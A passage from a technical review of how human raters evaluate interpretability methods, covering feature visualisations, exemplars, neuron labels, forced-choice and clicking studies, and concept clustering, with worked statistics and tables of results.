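| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Human 1 scored EnergyDPS and MACO almost the same. Human 3 gave MACO an average of 1.02, so almost all of its 100 grids must have received the lowest possible score. One explanation is that raters could still see a method's style when its name was hidden. MACO's images often have a distinctive high-frequency texture, and a rater who dislikes it may give every grid that has it a low score, whatever feature the grid shows.

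The disagreement also affects the published human averages. Zhou and colleagues give 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which match the mean of the first three raters only. With the fourth included, MACO averages 2.02 and DiffExplainer 1.79, so second and third place swap. With only four raters, one person's taste can decide any close comparison, but EnergyDPS stays well ahead at 2.88.

### Why a high rating can mislead

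People reward what looks right, and adding more raters would make the averages steadier without solving that problem. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, measured how far ratings of heatmaps depart from a fixed standard. They asked 200 crowdworkers to look at Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of cats and dogs and rate from 1 to 10 how well "the AI" was explaining the animal in the picture.

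Mohseni and colleagues then compared the ratings with two reference masks for each photograph. One was the exact outline of the animal. The other combined the markings of ten annotators, who had each selected the areas that best represented the animal, so it usually gave more weight to the face than to the flank. Ratings correlated only weakly with how well a heatmap matched the outline (r = 0.27) and moderately with how well it matched the annotators' markings (r = 0.43). Even the match with the annotators' markings accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings.

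No participant rated any heatmap below 3, although several heatmaps matched both masks very poorly. Most of these were for photographs with more than one animal, where the heatmap highlighted only one. Raters were also harsher on heatmaps that missed part of the animal than on those that spilled into the background. Appearance seems to have mattered too, since raters scored LIME's blocky heatmaps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the difference in how well they matched the annotators' markings did not explain the gap.

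People drew both masks, so neither shows which pixels the classifier used. The study therefore shows that quick ratings are an unreliable guide even to what other people consider a sensible heatmap. It is less clear how a good rater should have judged faithfulness. If the classifier relied on the background, as in the earlier basketball example, the raters' leniency happened to be right, but a rater who sees only the photograph and the heatmap cannot tell whether it did.

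A synthetic image that clearly shows a cat may still activate the "cat" unit by a different route through the network than photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on an unmodified copy of Inception-V1, an image classifier. They made a visualisation for each unit in the output layer, where each unit's class is known. They then ran the visualisations and ordinary photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer.

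The measure is the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause in a layer, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. A good visualisation of a cat should score close to 1 when compared with photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored around 0. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no more similar to those for the cat visualisation than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

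Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch continued into layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to form hypotheses rather than to confirm hypotheses. They also show that someone who controls a network can change its visualisations while barely affecting its normal behaviour.

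The experiment covers one older network and one standard way of making the images. VITAL and EnergyDPS are both designed to keep their images closer to real photographs, so they might do better. But an image generator trained on photographs will tend to produce something recognisable whatever the feature responds to, so a clarity rating does not separate what the feature contributed from what the generator added. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may favour natural-looking images and miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. When they replaced it with a generator trained only on faces, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

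Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Without further knowledge of the network, knowing exactly which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, doesn't guarantee better predictions of its activation than always guessing the midpoint between those two extremes. This is because units with the same extremes can behave very differently in between. Real units may be more predictable than this worst case, but the limit applies to any method that shows only what activates a unit most.

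Exemplars have a version of the same problem. A rater who sees a unit's strongest exemplars and a label can check whether the label covers them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of the activating images that the label covers. It misses false alarms, images that fit the label but do not activate the unit.

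Suppose a unit responds only to lizards, and someone labels it "animal". Every exemplar shows an animal, so a rater will accept the label and its recall is 100%. But the label also implies that the unit responds to dogs and birds, which it ignores. Raters never see images of dogs or birds, so making a label vaguer cannot lower its score on this test.

Showing raters only the strongest exemplars can also lead them to label a feature too narrowly. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball, but at high levels they consistently showed a tennis ball. Raters who saw only the high-activation images would probably call it a tennis-ball feature.

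### Scoring a label on the whole range of images

Oikarinen and colleagues designed a study that avoids these problems. Raters see 15 photographs and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle." A program then calculates how well their selections match the unit's activations. Raters do not see those activations or judge whether a label suits the unit, so they cannot favour a label because it sounds right.

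The match is a Pearson correlation over the whole dataset:

correlation = average over all images of [(activation − mean activation) × (concept − mean concept)] / (standard deviation of activation × standard deviation of concept)

Here "concept" is 1 if the image contains the labelled thing and 0 if it does not. False alarms lower the correlation, and so do activating images that the label misses. In the lizard example, suppose 1% of the images show a lizard, 40% show some animal, and the unit is either on or off. The label "lizard" has a correlation of 1 and "animal" has a correlation of about 0.12, although both have perfect recall.

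The calculation is expensive because it needs a judgement for every image in the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that three raters per image would cost about $600 for a single label on a single unit. Testing a random sample of images is cheaper but tends to fail because most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand contains a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

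Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and then correcting for the uneven selection. An image affects the correlation most when the unit's activation and the concept's value are both far from their averages. The activations are known, but the concept values have to come from raters, so they first estimated these values roughly with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They picked each image with a probability proportional to the size of its activation term multiplied by SigLIP's concept term, plus a small constant so that every image had some chance.

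The correction weights each chosen image by its probability of being chosen under random sampling divided by its actual probability of being chosen. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling therefore counts for one twentieth as much. A poor guess from SigLIP should make the estimate noisier but not biased. In tests on units with known labels, this method needed about one thirtieth as many judgements as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

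### Noisy raters

The method still depends on the raters' answers, which vary a lot. For *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a study of 162 models, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers judge 1,059 dimensions. Each dimension is a pattern in how a model groups images. Raters looked at the 64 images that scored highest on a dimension and said whether these shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. The median rater agreed with the majority 67% of the time. When the researchers split the raters in half, the median agreement between the halves was 0.57.

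Mahner and colleagues describe the ratings as reliable. Agreement of 67% is far above the chance level of about 25%, but the typical rater differed from the majority on a third of the dimensions. Whether this disagreement matters depends on the size of the effect. Raters found no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that rarely reappeared from one model to another, compared with 4% of those that reappeared most. Disagreement of this size could not produce such a gap, but it could easily hide a difference as small as the one between gated and standard SAEs.

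Oikarinen and colleagues measured their raters' errors. They chose five units with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", for which the dataset already had correct labels, and had nine crowdworkers judge each of 300 images. The workers were wrong 13% of the time. They all had long records of approved work, but they spent only about 15 seconds on each task of 15 images.

When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% can make most of a rater's yes answers wrong. Suppose that 10 images in 1,000 contain the concept. A rater will correctly say yes to about 9 of those, and wrongly say yes to about 129 of the other 990, so about 94% of the yes answers are mistakes. Importance sampling can increase the effect of a mistake, because an ordinary image that was unlikely to be chosen gets a large weight if it is chosen.

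The usual remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead, which combines the answers with a prior, the probability that the image contains the concept before anyone has looked:

probability = prior × P(answers if present) / [prior × P(answers if present) + (1 − prior) × P(answers if absent)]

With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, three yes answers out of three give:

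0.01 × 0.87³ / (0.01 × 0.87³ + 0.99 × 0.13³) ≈ 0.75

If two raters say yes and one says no, the result is very different:

0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 / (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) ≈ 0.06

A majority vote would record the concept as present, although it is probably absent. The raters are equally reliable, so one yes cancels the no and leaves the evidence of a single yes, which is usually a mistake when the concept is rare.

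Using the same 1% prior for every image did only about as well as a majority vote. One likely reason is that 1% is too low for many of the images raters saw, since the sampling favours images that probably contain the concept. The improvement came from giving each image its own prior, based on SigLIP's estimate. If SigLIP gives the concept a 50% probability, two yes answers out of three raise it to 0.87, compared with 0.06 under the 1% prior. With these priors, the researchers needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

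The drawback is that the score no longer comes only from people. The main study used two raters per image and allowed SigLIP's prior to range from 0.001 to 0.999. Two raters cannot overrule a prior at either limit: two no answers lower the probability only to 0.96 from the upper limit, and two yes answers raise it only to 0.04 from the lower one. Oikarinen and colleagues call this a hybrid of human and model judgement, and also report results with the flat 1% prior in place of SigLIP's.

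Their formula also assumes that all raters are equally reliable and make mistakes independently. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If a photograph of a newt looks like a lizard, three raters may all make the same mistake, so their three yes answers are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The Dawid-Skene model drops the first assumption. It estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the more accurate raters.

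Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, used that model in a study of automatic explanations for errors in networks that estimate depth from a photograph. One such explanation is "reflective surface". The procedure would also suit a study of visualisations, although these explanations are not visualisations themselves. Five raters completed 20 practice items with feedback, then chose a cause for each of 300 regions where a network had failed, without seeing the automatic label. The researchers registered the protocol in advance, including a minimum level of agreement between raters and a rule for excluding careless ones. The automatic labels agreed with the raters' consensus barely more often than chance (kappa 0.05), although one of the labels had matched existing annotations well.

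### Which labels did best

With both improvements, Oikarinen and colleagues could test a label with 90 images and two raters per image. At $0.004 per judgement, that costs $0.72. They tested 1,000 combinations of unit and label for $720, and estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with random sampling and ordinary ways of combining answers.

The study compared five methods of labelling on 100 random units from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" to two parts "cat", but here it could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect matches units to concepts with the help of CLIP, and INVERT uses the dataset's own class labels. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model describe the strongest exemplars, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also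 edit images and test the results. These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, flat prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

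Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activations, while the language-model methods use the strongest exemplars and produce labels that are too specific. Linear Explanations also labelled a whole layer of ResNet-50 in about an hour, compared with about 255 hours for MAIA.

The size of the lead is less certain. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior may have the same errors and score it too high. With the flat prior, its lead over the next method is only 0.02 to 0.03, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng, two of the study's four authors, also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The evidence that Linear Explanations beats CLIP-Dissect is weaker than the evidence that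 it beats MAIA, though none of this suggests that another method was better.

All the correlations are low. At the highest, 0.238, the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation. The correlations are lowered by rater errors and because a single yes-or-no concept cannot capture different strengths of activation. Still, these labels are much less complete than one might expect of automatic labels from Network Dissection's 71% acceptance rate, although that study used a different network and different labels.

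The results cover late layers of two classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features, whose strongest exemplars may be more representative. Crowdworkers may also favour simple labels over ones that need expert knowledge. The design scores a written label, so it doesn't test the idea of a unit that a person forms by looking at exemplars or a synthetic image. Testing that idea requires asking the person to predict what the unit will do.

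## Studies that ask raters to predict what a unit responds to

When raters predict which photographs activate a unit, the experimenter can check their answers by running the network, which isn't possible with ratings. An image that looks clear but suggests the wrong concept would get a high rating, but it would also lead raters to make wrong predictions, which this check can catch.

Raters in a prediction test don't have to describe in words what the unit responds to, so the test can cover textures and shapes that have no name. But people can sometimes reach the right answer without learning much from the visualisation. How much these experiments show depends on how well their designers dealt with that problem.

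### One forced-choice trial

Most of the studies use a trial that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The participant sees two sets of nine reference images. The images on the left activate the unit least, and those on the right activate it most. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

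For example, the images on the right might show a zebra, a deckchair and a barcode, and the ones on the left lawns and clouds. If the queries are a striped awning and a bowl of soup, the awning is the obvious choice. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside the awning to record both the choice and their confidence in it, and then sees the correct answer. They don't need to know what a neural network is, because they only have to match a photograph to the set it fits better.

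The experimenter can then change the references and keep everything else the same. If raters do better with one kind of reference than with another, that kind was more informative about the unit.

### Exemplars against feature visualisations

Borowski and colleagues measured how much ten people in a laboratory learned from feature visualisations, and included exemplars only as a simple baseline. They used Inception-V1, the older image classifier that Geirhos and colleagues also studied. Participants were right on 82% of trials with feature visualisations (±4 points, roughly a 95% interval) and 92% with exemplars (±2). Without any reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. They were also more confident with exemplars, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

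Feature visualisations helped by around 30 points, but the baseline helped more. One objection is that exemplars have an unfair advantage when the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but synthetic images might still be better for some narrower purpose.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the presentation. When shown only one strongly activating image, participants scored 73% if it was an exemplar and 64% if it was synthetic. When shown the full display of nine images from each extreme, they scored 91% with exemplars and 72% with synthetic images. One exemplar was therefore about as informative as eighteen synthetic images. Participants in the first experiment had scored 82% with the full synthetic display, so results from groups this small can differ by ten points.

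Experts did no better than non-experts (p = 0.44), and units that researchers had chosen as especially readable were only slightly easier than random ones. Neither comparison is large enough to rule out a modest difference, but the finding about experts still encouraged later researchers to recruit crowdworkers.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing queries from the two ends of the unit's activation range, so their accuracy figures are closer to an upper limit on what people can learn from these images than to a typical result.

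### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation claim that a synthetic image should contain only what raises a unit's activation. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, the image might show nothing but eyes. The exemplars for the same unit will show whole dogs, so a viewer can't tell whether the eyes, the snout or the fur matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this advantage should help raters.

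Participants in one study saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1, each with a plain square covering part of it. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activates the unit strongly. Because both copies come from the same photograph, knowing only the unit's general subject, such as dogs, isn't enough to tell which copy is correct.

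Four groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw a different kind of reference: synthetic images, exemplars, a mixture of the two, or exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references. The group shown synthetic images was right 68% of the time (67% in the paper's main text), and the other three groups shown references were right 66% or 67% of the time. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so synthetic images could have a small advantage over the other references, but a large one is unlikely.

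The group without references scored 60%, so synthetic images add 8 points, not the 18 that a comparison with guessing would suggest. People can do better than 50% without references because a square over a dog's face is more likely to matter than a square over the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform patch.

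Inattentive crowdworkers probably don't explain most of the difficulty, since two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The blurred exemplars helped no more than ordinary ones, even though they made it nearly obvious which patch mattered. The task itself probably caused part of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can cover several features at once or only half of one. Results also depended heavily on the unit. Participants did well on one that responded to something yellow and black, but scored clearly below 50% on another. Agreement between participants was modest, with kappa values of 0.40 at most.

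### Nine models and harder queries

Both experiments used a single old network, and there were reasons to hope that newer ones would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several concepts, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks are easier to understand in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the study that cost $12,000.

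They returned to the original forced choice and ran it on nine models, ranging from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The researchers kept the 76,000 answers that passed all their checks. These checks excluded people who failed the practice trials or the obvious trials hidden among the real ones, so the scores reflect careful raters who had already shown that they could do the task.

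With exemplars, participants were right about 80% of the time on every model. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found no difference that large between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and accurate classifiers were no easier than weaker ones. Participants also did better with exemplars than with feature visualisations on all seven models for which the researchers made both. The researchers made no feature visualisations for the two vision transformers because they found no sound way to do so.

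The 80% score may overstate how well people understood these units, because the photographs in each trial came from the extreme end of a set of about 1.3 million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme queries and the same references. In the version closest to the original, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Accuracy with exemplars fell sharply, and accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to 50%. Accuracy with exemplars fell further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

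This fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that knowing a unit's extremes need not help anyone predict what it does in between. The harder test could still be unfair if units respond to one thing at the top of their range and another just below it. The researchers looked at 15 units and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top. This is some evidence that the test was fair, but the units came from a different network from the two in the harder test, and a smooth taper doesn't prove that the content stays the same. The DINOv3 feature that Zhou and colleagues examined shifted from tennis courts to tennis balls as activation rose. Whether or not the test was fair, people who have seen only the strongest exemplars know little about how the unit behaves on most photographs.

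### An inflated chance level

Another problem with the forced choice is that participants can score above chance even when the references reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by rerunning the test on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the exact middle of each unit's ranking. With such uninformative references, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

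The remaining clue was the other set of reference images, which activate the unit least. In one published trial, those images show corn. A participant who sees corn in one of the queries can rule it out and pick the other, knowing only one thing that the unit does not respond to. Borowski and colleagues had noticed signs of this in 2020. Three of their participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, and the researchers wrote that they were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

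The 95% intervals are 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32. These intervals assume that all trials are independent, but each participant answered 40, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. This hardly weakens the conclusion that the ResNet-50 result is above 50%, but it makes the same conclusion less certain for ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues argue that the problem reverses an earlier ranking. In the 2023 study, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Another way to correct for a baseline is to also divide by the room above it, as the formula for kappa does. That room is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, so the results are 23 / 40 = 0.575 and 26.4 / 46.4 = 0.569, which is practically a tie. It is safer to conclude that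 the original three-point gap is not evidence that either model is easier to understand. The 2023 study had not treated a gap of that size as important either.

The earlier scores can also be defended as they are. The weakly activating images are part of the display, and someone who learns that a unit doesn't respond to corn has learned something about the unit. To measure how useful the whole display is, the right comparison is with people who see no references, and Borowski and colleagues found that they score close to 50%. The baseline from Colin and colleagues is suited to testing whether people understand what the unit does respond to. Researchers who compare models usually want to know that, but they have the corrected baseline for only two of the nine models. The Machine Interpretability Score probably has the same flaw, because it predicts how well people do at this task.

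### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. Both tasks begin by showing raters a synthetic image made with MACO for one SAE feature, along with nine exemplars and a heatmap over each exemplar that shows where the feature fires. The heatmaps come from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

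In the clicking task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature fires. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

The experimenters scored each click by looking up its position in the RISE heatmap of the new photograph. They first converted the value at that point into a percentile, so a click at 0.85 is on a spot with a higher value than 85% of the image. But percentiles mean different things for different features. If a feature fires on one small spot, most of the heatmap is near zero and even the average value sits at a high percentile. Colin and colleagues therefore fixed the score at 0.5 for a click on a spot with exactly the average value. Writing p for the percentile of the click and m for the percentile of the average:

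score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the average activation is at percentile 0.70. A click at 0.85 is halfway from the average to the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click at 0.35 is halfway from the average to the bottom, so it scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25.

Random clicking would not usually average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Random clicks land at every percentile equally often. In this example, 70% of them would fall below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75, giving 0.40 overall. For a more concentrated feature with its average at percentile 0.90, random clicks would average 0.30. The scale is therefore a little harsher on concentrated features.

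A bigger gap is that nobody did the clicking task without the display. The researchers chose the features that mattered most to a classification, and such features probably tend to fire on the main object. Someone who ignored the display and clicked on the animal in every photograph might score well above 0.5, much as people without references scored 60% on the covered photographs. Readers can use the scores to compare models, but not to tell how much the display helped.

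The descriptions are harder to score. The researchers cropped each of the nine exemplars to a small square around the point where the feature fires most, then used CLIP to measure how closely the description matches the squares. They also measured agreement, or how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are, with a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

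Participants came from the recruitment site Prolific. Of about 440 people, 377 passed the checks, and they gave roughly 13,400 usable answers. For each model, the clicking task used 559 photographs and the three most important features for each photograph, a total of between 545 and 1,305 different features. Most of the 2023 study tested far fewer units, 84 per model, but collected far more answers about each. A pilot with 80 units had suggested that a model's average becomes stable faster by testing more units than by asking more people about each. The pilot exaggerates the benefit, because any 60 of those 80 units will have an average close to that of the full set, but the reasoning is sound for comparing whole models.

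### Results for six models

The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers adapt for many tasks, and all are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The table gives the median scores for clicks and descriptions, with the confidence ratings in the last row. The second row gives scores for the same clicks against heatmaps from another algorithm, HSIC.

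| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, RISE heatmaps (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Clicks, HSIC heatmaps (out of 100) | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Match between description and images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
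| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The supervised model, ViT-B, scores higher than all four foundation models on clicks, descriptions and agreement, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The conclusion is stronger because the clicking and description tasks have so little in common that a quirk of the clicking score could not affect the descriptions.

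The size of the gap is less certain, because clicks are scored against heatmaps and nobody knows whether the heatmaps are right. With RISE heatmaps, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points. With HSIC, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order survives, which is true of the top and bottom of the table but less so of the middle. Participants had also studied RISE heatmaps just before clicking, so they may have learned where RISE tends to put its bright spots as well as where the feature fires. That could be one reason why every model scores lower with HSIC, though HSIC may also be noisier.

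Using CLIP to score the descriptions could bias the results, since CLIP is also one of the six models being compared. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models. ViT-B always came first among the five models of its size and SigLIP always came last, even when a version of SigLIP was used for scoring.

The meaning of the score is less clear. Unrelated descriptions and images score 0.19 on average, the highest scores are around 0.35, and the six models differ by only 0.021. In one of the paper's examples, describing a feature as a stingray's bulging eyes instead of a stingray raises the score by about 0.03, which is more than the spread between models.

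A good match also shows only that the words suit the pictures, which is closer to showing that a description is plausible than that it predicts what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues write that they have no reliable way to test a free-text description against the network. Oikarinen and colleagues' method comes close, because it checks whether the images that fit a label are the ones that activate the unit. At their price of $0.72 per label, checking all 4,470 descriptions would cost about $3,200.

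Confidence was a poor guide to which models people understood. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, although it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on the match between descriptions and images. Across the six models, the correlation between confidence and the two description scores was about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, in which confident answers were more often right for nearly every model when people saw exemplars. Both results can be true, because the earlier one compares answers about the same model, while the newer one compares averages between models. People may have a fair sense of which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. A researcher could therefore be able to tell which individual features are puzzling, but still be wrong that one model's features are clearer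 than another's.

The evidence for what explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how interpretable a model was and how well it classified or segmented images, and concluded that the two are unrelated. But with six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. These correlations were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a trade-off between interpretability and performance remains possible.

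They did find a strong correlation with locality, meaning how far a feature's activation concentrates in one part of the image. The correlation was 0.91 for clicks and 0.99 for the match between descriptions and images. This makes sense, because a small bright spot gives people something definite to look at. The scoring scale can't have produced the result, since it penalises concentrated features more. However, in the 2023 study Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found almost none. The difference may come from the tasks, from using neurons instead of SAE features, or from having six models. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on clicks, but the two models differ in other ways too.

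### Whether the units should be neurons

The older studies tested single channels, which are banks of neurons. Colin and colleagues tested SAE features instead because they accepted the common view that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and no visualisation could make such a neuron seem coherent. However, the features an SAE finds depend partly on its random start. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Scoring only the features that reappeared changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the features that didn't reappear.

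In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function, and that researchers misread the famous examples of neurons that mix concepts. One example is a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* in IBTimes UK, Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed V shape that both have. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

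Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported a compatible result for language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason to prefer the SAE, and used this finding to build a system that traces circuits directly through neurons.

If most neurons do respond mainly to one concept, researchers could run the clicking and describing tasks on neurons directly, and the results would no longer depend on how somebody trained an SAE. This would also help to settle the dispute, because researchers can test whether people who have seen a neuron's exemplars can point to where it fires in a new photograph, whereas whether a V shape is one concept or several is partly a matter of definition. Colin and colleagues mention their earlier experiment on older image networks, which found that testing only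 neurons can hide differences between models. That experiment used a protocol similar to the forced choice, so elimination may have inflated its scores too.

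## Studies that ask raters to compare clusterings

Concept clusters are harder to test than units. Raters can try to predict a unit's activation, but a cluster's members depend on the clustering algorithm, which could have grouped the activations differently. Researchers therefore test whether a cluster's members visibly belong together, or whether one clustering makes more sense to people than another, and rarely whether a cluster is correct.

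### How an algorithm forms clusters

Dalvi and colleagues treated BERT's activations for each word occurrence as a point in space, and started with every point as its own cluster. At each step, their algorithm merged the two clusters whose merger would least increase the spread of points around their cluster's average. For clusters A and B, the increase is:

increase = (size of A × size of B) / (size of A + size of B) × (distance between their averages)²

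The penalty for merging two single points at a distance of 2 is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The penalty for merging two clusters of 100 points each, whose averages are equally far apart, is 50 × 4 = 200, so the algorithm tends to join small clusters first. It stops when it reaches the number of clusters the researchers asked for.

The activations don't determine how many clusters there should be. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing the number automatically, found the results unreliable, and chose 1,000 by hand to avoid both huge clusters and fragments with fewer than five different words. They also asked annotators whether a cluster would still be meaningful if it were combined with its nearest neighbour in the merging order, such as American rock bands with British ones. Annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters (76%), so most of the clusters would also have made sense at a coarser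 setting.

Clusters of images depend on similar choices. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, took the 100 images that most activated one neuron in the image classifier Inception-V3, all of them underwater scenes. The clustering algorithm split them into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral at one distance threshold and kept them together at a higher one, and either result seems reasonable. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, describe a clearer case, a direction that responded to parts of police vans and to dogs' paws. Clustering separated the police logo from the dog fur, and few people would want to merge those clusters.

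The display can also look tidier than the activations behind it. O'Mahony and colleagues removed outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. For a neuron that responded to apples, sports and a net-like pattern, this filtering removed the net-like images, so viewers would see only apples and sports.

### The trouble with asking whether a cluster is meaningful

Annotators in a study by Dalvi and colleagues accepted 87% of the clusters as meaningful, but any semantic, grammatical or spelling pattern counted, and the study included no random groups of words for comparison.

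The reported kappa of 0.61 also overstates the agreement between annotators, because it compares each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which that annotator helped to decide. On average, an annotator matched the final answer on 91.7% of clusters. If the final answer was always the majority's, the three annotators must have split two to one on about a quarter of the clusters, and any two of them would agree about 83% of the time. Since they said yes to nearly nine clusters in ten, chance agreement is about 78%, so kappa between annotators would be only about 0.25. This estimate would be higher if the annotators sometimes settled a disagreement in favour of the minority.

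### Finding the intruder

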